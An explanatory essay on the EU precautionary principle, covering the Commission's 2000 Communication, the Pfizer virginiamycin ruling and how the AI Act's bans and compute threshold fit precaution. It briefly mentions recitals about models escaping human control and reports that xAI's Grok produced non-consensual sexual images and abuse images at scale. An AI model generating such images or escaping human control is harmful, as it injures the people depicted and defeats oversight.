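The European Commission distinguished the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists build into their own work. A toxicologist who divides a safe dose for rats by a safety factor before applying it to people is making a prudent scientific estimate. The precautionary principle applies when the data are inadequate even for that kind of estimate, and politicians are responsible for applying it.

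When both preconditions are met, the authority must still decide whether to act. The Commission called this an "eminently political" decision, which depends on how much risk society will accept. The authority does not have to ban anything. It may instead fund research, inform the public or issue a recommendation, and the Commission expressly counted doing nothing as a legitimate response.

Critics find the principle vague, and their complaint is strongest against the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern", which sets no measurable threshold. Two governments with the same evidence could lawfully reach opposite results. In *Arbitrary and Capricious* (2004), the American lawyer Gary Marchant and the health physicist Kenneth Mossman argued that the European courts had applied the principle inconsistently for this reason. The Commission replied that proportionality also began as a general idea,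 which officials and judges defined case by case. That is a fair answer about procedure, since a court can check whether anyone carried out an evaluation, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know in advance how much suspicion will be enough to justify action.

### Conditions on the measure

Once an authority decides to act, the European Commission set six conditions. None of them was invented for precaution. The first five apply to any management of risk, including cases where the science is settled. (EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official online summary, therefore lists five principles and treats the burden of proof separately.)

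**Proportionality** means that a measure must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. Authorities should consider milder options such as tighter controls, provisional limits or advice to vulnerable groups. A total ban may be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others. When harm surfaces ten or twenty years after exposure, authorities must take the long-term effects into account, because they can only reduce exposure while it is happening.

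**Non-discrimination** requires treating like cases alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. Britain complained that the beef ban singled it out, and the Commission answered that 99.7% of confirmed BSE cases had occurred there.

This condition is the Commission's main answer to the charge of disguised protectionism, the objection that governments will cite health risks to keep out cheaper foreign goods. The Commission said it wrote the guidelines partly to prevent such abuse. The condition rules out measures that openly favour domestic goods, but it does less to prevent strict measures that apply to everyone and mainly hurt foreign producers. Tsunehiro Otsuki, John Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh, in *Saving Two in a Billion* (2001), estimated that the EU's limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould, would cost African exporters of cereals, dried fruit and nuts 670 million dollars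 a year compared with the international standard, and would prevent between one and two deaths per billion people in Europe. Their figures came from a model, and later work on groundnuts found little effect on trade, but a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt foreign producers most.

**Consistency.** A measure should be similar in scope to those already taken in comparable fields where the data are complete.

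The authority must compare the likely benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term, and the measure must bring an overall advantage in reducing risk. The authority should include an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. It should also consider how effective the different options are and how acceptable they are to the public, and it should give health more weight than economic considerations.

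Environmental groups feared that even this gave costs too much weight. A week before the Commission adopted the text, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of such groups, urged it not to restrict use of the principle for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). The Commission could reply that it had given priority to health and that the treaty article itself requires attention to costs. But the groups' concern was reasonable, because officials deciding on a ban can usually count its costs easily, while the harm it might avoid is by definition uncertain.

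The history of BSE supports them. The European Environment Agency noted that about 1,200 clinically sick cattle were recorded in Britain in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and that most were sold as food. Removing those animals would have cost little public money. By 1996 the Commission was defending emergency measures worth about 2.5 billion ecus, the forerunner of the euro.

Under the Commission's 2000 Communication, a precautionary measure may stay in force as long as the data remain incomplete and the risk seems too high to impose on society. It needs no fixed expiry date, because how long it lasts depends on the progress of knowledge. Research therefore has to continue, and the authority must reconsider the measure when results come in.

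An authority may decide who has to produce the missing scientific evidence. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, European law already treats a substance as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. Most other goods need no prior approval, and a consumer or public authority may have to show the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that task to the producer, but the European Commission insisted on deciding this case by case and rejected a general rule. Many summaries of the principle nonetheless present a reversed burden of proof as its core.

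### The Pfizer case

The principle's fullest early test in court concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer. The drug belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use against dangerous infections. Regulators feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to humans.

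Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in early 1998, and Sweden, which had stopped using antibiotics this way in 1986, asked for a change in Community law. In December 1998 the Council withdrew approval for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics and left four others on the market. Pfizer sued, and in June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, refused to suspend the ban, saying that economic interests could not outweigh public health (*Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). The court gave its full judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), on 11 September 2002. The judges treated the Commission's guidelines as a summary of the law as it already stood in 1998, so the case can be followed through the steps in those guidelines.

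Nobody disputed that the harm was conceivable, but Pfizer argued that the authorities had to show it was probable. It also argued that a demand for zero risk would be impossible to meet and would stop innovation. The Court of First Instance agreed with the second point. Scientists can never prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no risk now or in future, so a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture, can't justify a ban. The authorities don't need conclusive proof, but the available data must support the risk well enough, even if its reality and extent remain uncertain.

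The scientific evaluation was a problem for the Council because its own experts had disagreed with the ban. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use streptogramins. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied briefly that it contained no new information.

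*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), a commentary on the ruling, reports that the court allowed the Council to depart from the committee's opinion only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Expert advice had to be excellent, independent and transparent, and the authorities normally had to obtain it. The court found that the committee's short remark on the rat study was not a proper opinion, but accepted this as an exception because the Council already had the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments.

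The judges reasoned that what risk society should bear was a political decision for the Council, because scientists have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. The Council was entitled to protect a drug that doctors might need later, because resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread.

Pfizer's objections to the measure itself correspond closely to the Commission's conditions. On proportionality, Pfizer argued that doctors' overuse of antibiotics was the main cause of resistance and that the Council should have waited for research already under way. The court answered that better prescribing would complement the ban but could not replace it, and that a duty to wait for results would defeat the purpose of precaution. On consistency, the Council had a general policy of banning feed antibiotics that human medicine also needed. In the parallel *Alpharma* case, the court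 accepted this approach for bacitracin zinc, although the committee had never given an opinion on that drug, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), which reprints the court's press release.

Pfizer also complained that Europe still imported meat from countries that allowed virginiamycin. The ban was the opposite of protectionist, since it burdened European farmers and spared their foreign competitors. The Court of First Instance found that imports amounted to only 2.3% of Community meat production, and held that the Council could deal with domestic production, the larger source, first.

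Industry associations raised a more serious objection, that the ban would create the risk it was meant to reduce. They argued that without growth promoters, animals would fall ill more often, farmers would give them larger doses as medicine, and some would turn to illegal additives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He reasoned that regulation also carries risks, so a principle that forbids every uncertain risk would forbid both action and inaction. The Commission's guidelines avoid this paralysis by requiring officials to compare acting with not acting, but the outcome then depends on how carefully they do it.

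The judges considered Sweden's experience after its 1986 ban. Animal health suffered for about three years, then farmers improved hygiene, and total antibiotic use in livestock fell. Productivity recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2% lower. The judges conceded that Sweden produced no more than 1.5% of the Community's meat and kept its animals less densely than Denmark or the Netherlands, so results elsewhere might be worse. They also noted the view that small doses over a long period breed more resistance than large doses over a short one. They found that, on this evidence, the Council's ban was not manifestly inappropriate. That standard gave the Council wide discretion, and the court did not decide whether the ban was the best choice.

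Pfizer argued that a company with an approved product should not have to prove its safety again. The Council replied that new evidence entitled it to ask for such proof. The court took a position between the two, requiring the authorities to produce solid indications of a risk but then allowing them to act against the product despite remaining doubt. This lowered the standard of proof for the state without requiring the producer to prove safety.

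The Council had called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. It never restored virginiamycin, and from January 2006 the EU banned all antibiotics as growth promoters. A World Health Organization panel that reviewed Denmark's experience in 2003 found much less resistance in farm animals and lower antibiotic use overall. Vets were treating more young pigs for diarrhoea, as the industry had predicted, and the panel could not yet measure any benefit to human patients.

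## The AI Act and the claim that precaution is Europe's default

When EU lawmakers want the precautionary principle to govern a field, they usually write it into the law. They wrote into REACH, the 2006 chemicals regulation, that the principle underpins its provisions, and they required that the 2023 consumer product safety regulation be applied with due account of it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence of June 2024, does not name the principle.

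### From the robotics resolution to the Act

The precautionary principle did appear early in the AI Act's drafting history. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robots, and annexed a code of conduct for engineers to its resolution. Under the code, "robotics research activities should be conducted in accordance with the precautionary principle". Engineers were to anticipate effects on safety and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection. This wording is close to that of the 2000 Communication, but the code was voluntary and covered only research.

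The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 instead proposed binding rules only for high-risk uses, to keep the burden proportionate. It sought both "trust", meaning protection for citizens, and "excellence", meaning investment for industry. The proposal of April 2021 described "a proportionate regulatory system centred on a well-defined risk-based regulatory approach". Neither document gives the precautionary principle as its basis. The impact assessment published with the proposal compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, and chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. It conceded that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce". Under the 2000 Communication, a precautionary argument could have started from that scarcity, but the Commission defended its choice mainly on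 grounds of proportionality.

Recital 26 of the final Act describes a "clearly defined risk-based approach", which fits the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A regulator using this approach needs some estimate of both, whereas precaution is meant for cases where nobody can supply one. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies are such cases because their probable effects are incalculable.

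The Act is typical of EU digital law in not formally invoking the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, reviewed the EU's main digital laws and concluded that the EU had not formally invoked the principle in digital policy in the past decade. They do see elements of it in the Act's bans and in its threshold for the largest models. The principle also applies indirectly to some AI through the consumer product regulation, which serves as a safety net for AI products that the Act does not class as high-risk.

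### What the Act requires

Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. The bans have applied since February 2025.

Providers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting certain duties. High-risk systems are safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems with listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the training data, document the system and make human oversight possible, taking account of the state of the art. German law had applied the same changing standard to chimneys. For most of the listed uses, providers certify their own compliance. They can also avoid most of the duties by declaring that a listed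 system poses no significant risk. Vargas and De Gregorio contrast this with medicines, where companies run the trials but a public agency decides on approval.

The third element concerns general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

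The Commission can amend the threshold and the list of high-risk uses without a new law. It must also review the bans every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change them.

### The threshold under the 2000 Communication

The Communication covers potential dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the EU's lower court referred more broadly to public health, safety and the environment. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly fits this wording, since it includes harm to public health and safety. The Act's recitals mention help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The definition also includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", which the Communication does not cover.

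The recitals satisfy the first precondition, since they identify potentially harmful effects. The threshold does not meet the second, which requires a scientific evaluation as complete as possible. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so its impact assessment did not examine them, and the negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in late 2023 without a new assessment. Critics say that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold high enough to spare two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The number of operations is also only a proxy for danger, because a well-trained smaller model can outperform a larger one. The Act partly makes up for the missing evaluation by requiring providers to evaluate their models once they cross the threshold.

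The threshold does well on proportionality. A provider whose model crosses it must carry out testing and reporting but may still sell the model. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The rule treats European and foreign companies alike, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so that similar cases can be treated the same way. Consistency is harder to judge. The nearest comparison is probably the EU's law on industrial accidents, which imposes extra duties on a site once it stores more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical. But nobody can estimate the harm from a given amount of computation the way toxicologists can roughly estimate the harm from a tonne of chlorine.

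The legislators published no comparison of the costs and benefits of this threshold, so it also falls short on that condition. It meets the duty of review better than most measures, because the Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators as training methods improve, and incident reports should supply some of the missing evidence. How much they will supply is uncertain because, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the duty to report depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear.

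The burden of proof shifts partly to the company. The authority need not show that a model above the threshold is dangerous, and a company that disagrees must produce the evidence. The Communication allows such a shift case by case.

### The ban on reading emotions at work

The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly required users of emotion recognition to tell people about it. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban with narrow exceptions, and in 2023 Parliament pressed for a ban in specific settings. The final rule bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons.

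The feared harms are discrimination and intrusion into private life, so the ban falls mostly outside the Communication's scope. It can meet the first precondition only if a violation of rights counts as a harmful effect.

There was relevant science for the second. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on faces and found that people often don't scowl when angry, and scowl for many other reasons. The Act's recitals cite similar doubts about reliability. But the virginiamycin case depended on an open scientific question, whereas here the research gives fairly good grounds to think that the product works badly, and a system that worked perfectly might be even more intrusive. Lawmakers mainly had to judge how closely an employer may watch its staff, and more research would not settle that.

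The ban on emotion recognition is easier to defend as proportionate because it has exceptions and covers only workplaces and schools, though lawmakers could have imposed the milder high-risk duties that they chose for emotion recognition elsewhere. That difference also raises a question of consistency. The recitals justify it by the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils, which is a plausible reason to treat an office differently from a shop. The ban does not discriminate between suppliers, since all of them face the same rule. Nobody weighed its benefits and costs in any detail.

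Judged against the Communication, the ban is weakest on revision. The annual review has no research programme attached, and the Commission cannot lift the ban by itself. There is also no burden of proof to shift, because a company that proved its software accurate would still be breaking the law. The ban resembles an ordinary prohibition in labour or privacy law more than a provisional measure pending further data.

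### What kind of law is it?

Several lawyers read the Act as a mixture of precaution and proportionality. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, treats the bans as a de facto application of the precautionary principle and the graded duties as proportionality. It compares the Act with a British rule of safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, intolerable risks are forbidden, and the lowest risks are left alone. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it gains. The comparison explains the duties for high-risk systems well. The article is less convincing on the bans, because legislators can forbid a practice for its severe harms without being uncertain about them, and the case of emotion recognition suggests that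 they did.

Others complain that the Act is not risk-based enough. It has no general test for weighing a system's benefits against its dangers. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, so a diagnostic program that nobody can fully explain may be acceptable if it is more accurate than a transparent one. It is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. Critics also object that lawmakers fixed the list of high-risk areas in advance with little evidence, so that a harmless tool may fall into a listed area and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. The Commission must consider benefits, among other factors, when it adds to the list, but the critics want them weighed separately and throughout.

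Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, explain the thin evidence differently. They studied the 2021 proposal and found that the Commission had set aside some of the views it gathered in public consultations, including views on whether to regulate AI as a whole or sector by sector. In their view, the Commission had chosen its approach beforehand and was giving legal form to European values. The risks the proposal addresses are mainly violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, for which no laboratory could establish a safe level.

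In *Monsanto* (2011), a case about France's suspension of genetically modified maize, the Court of Justice held that protective measures need a risk assessment that is as complete as possible and can't rest on scientifically unverified assumptions. Grozdanovski and De Cooman doubt that the evidence for the AI proposal would meet that standard. They cautiously expect that judges may apply a different standard to laws about rights, asking whether the Act fits EU values and existing legislation. If so, the Act would be upheld on grounds that have little to do with the precautionary principle.

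Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think that protecting rights is compatible with quantifying risk. On their reading, lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to rights against a system's purpose, which is why the ban on reading emotions at work exempts medical uses. They then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. On this reading the Act takes benefits into account, though less openly than its critics want. In practice, however, the Commission has given no method for calculating risk in any document from the impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Companies classify many of their own systems, so they can pick a method that produces a low score, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The lack of a method fits poorly with precaution, under which doubt should count in favour of protection.

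The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, criticizes the Act on the opposite assumption, that it is thoroughly precautionary. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the precautionary approach from the Maastricht Treaty through product safety law to the AI Act. It argues that such rules suited older AI systems built on big data but not language models, and it favors rules for specific applications. The objection has merit for general-purpose models, since a provider cannot list every use in advance. But the Act already regulates most AI by application, and its separate duties for large models are meant to address this problem. The paper also relied on a companion directive on liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

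### Does international law require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go much further than the EU has. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of human extinction. The argument has five premises:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero.
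2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to delay when the harm could be grave and irreversible.
3. This is a general principle of international law, and it extends beyond the environment.
4. The human right to life obliges states to take positive steps against threats to life.
5. Existing rules, the AI Act among them, do not deal with this threat.

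For the first premise they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language processing thought AI could lead to a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They add that respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. That figure seems to come from another survey they cite, by the research group AI Impacts, in which about half gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome and the median answer was 5%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such estimates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes their objection: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This alone is a weak reply to an argument from precaution, which is meant for cases where the probability is unknown. It is stronger when combined with the rule from *Pfizer* that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough, because someone must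 then show what evidence there is for the danger.

The fifth premise is weaker than it was. The Act's recitals mention loss of human control, although the Act never mentions extinction. Under the code of practice that the Commission published for large models in July 2025, companies are to assess the risk of loss of control.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the most open to challenge. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had become customary international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend in that direction. The International Court of Justice has mainly used precaution to interpret duties that states already have. These cases concerned food, the seabed and the environment, so applying the principle to AI would go further than any international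 court has clearly gone. Without that step, the argument would have to rest on the right to life alone. The UN's Human Rights Committee reads that right as covering reasonably foreseeable threats, which brings the dispute back to the first premise.

### The rules in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The technical standards that companies would use to prove compliance were late, so in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay is hard to reconcile with a precautionary default, since it leaves people without the planned protection while companies wait for standards. The negotiators also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual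 images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. This ban was prevention rather than precaution, because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced such images on a large scale a few months earlier.

Large models are on a different timetable. Their providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

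In 2013 the heads of twelve large companies, organised by an industry group called the European Risk Forum, asked the EU to adopt an "innovation principle". It would require officials considering precautionary legislation to take full account of the effect on innovation as well. The Council endorsed the idea in 2016, and the Commission uses it when preparing laws, but it isn't in the treaties. In this mild form it adds little to the Communication, which already requires officials to compare the costs of acting and not acting. American advocates mean something stronger by it. In a report announced in ITIF (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation set the innovation principle against precaution and complained that AI policy was too concerned with hypothetical worst cases.

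Much of the talk of a European default comes from this American debate. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) equates precaution with "permissioned innovation", in which the law restricts experiments until someone has approved them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come close to this, although the company usually approves its own system. But a default is the rule that applies when nobody has decided otherwise, and a system that appears on no list and crosses no threshold can go on sale without any duties under the Act. The Commission expected most AI systems to fall into this group. For these systems, permission is the default, and lawmakers have to justify each exception.
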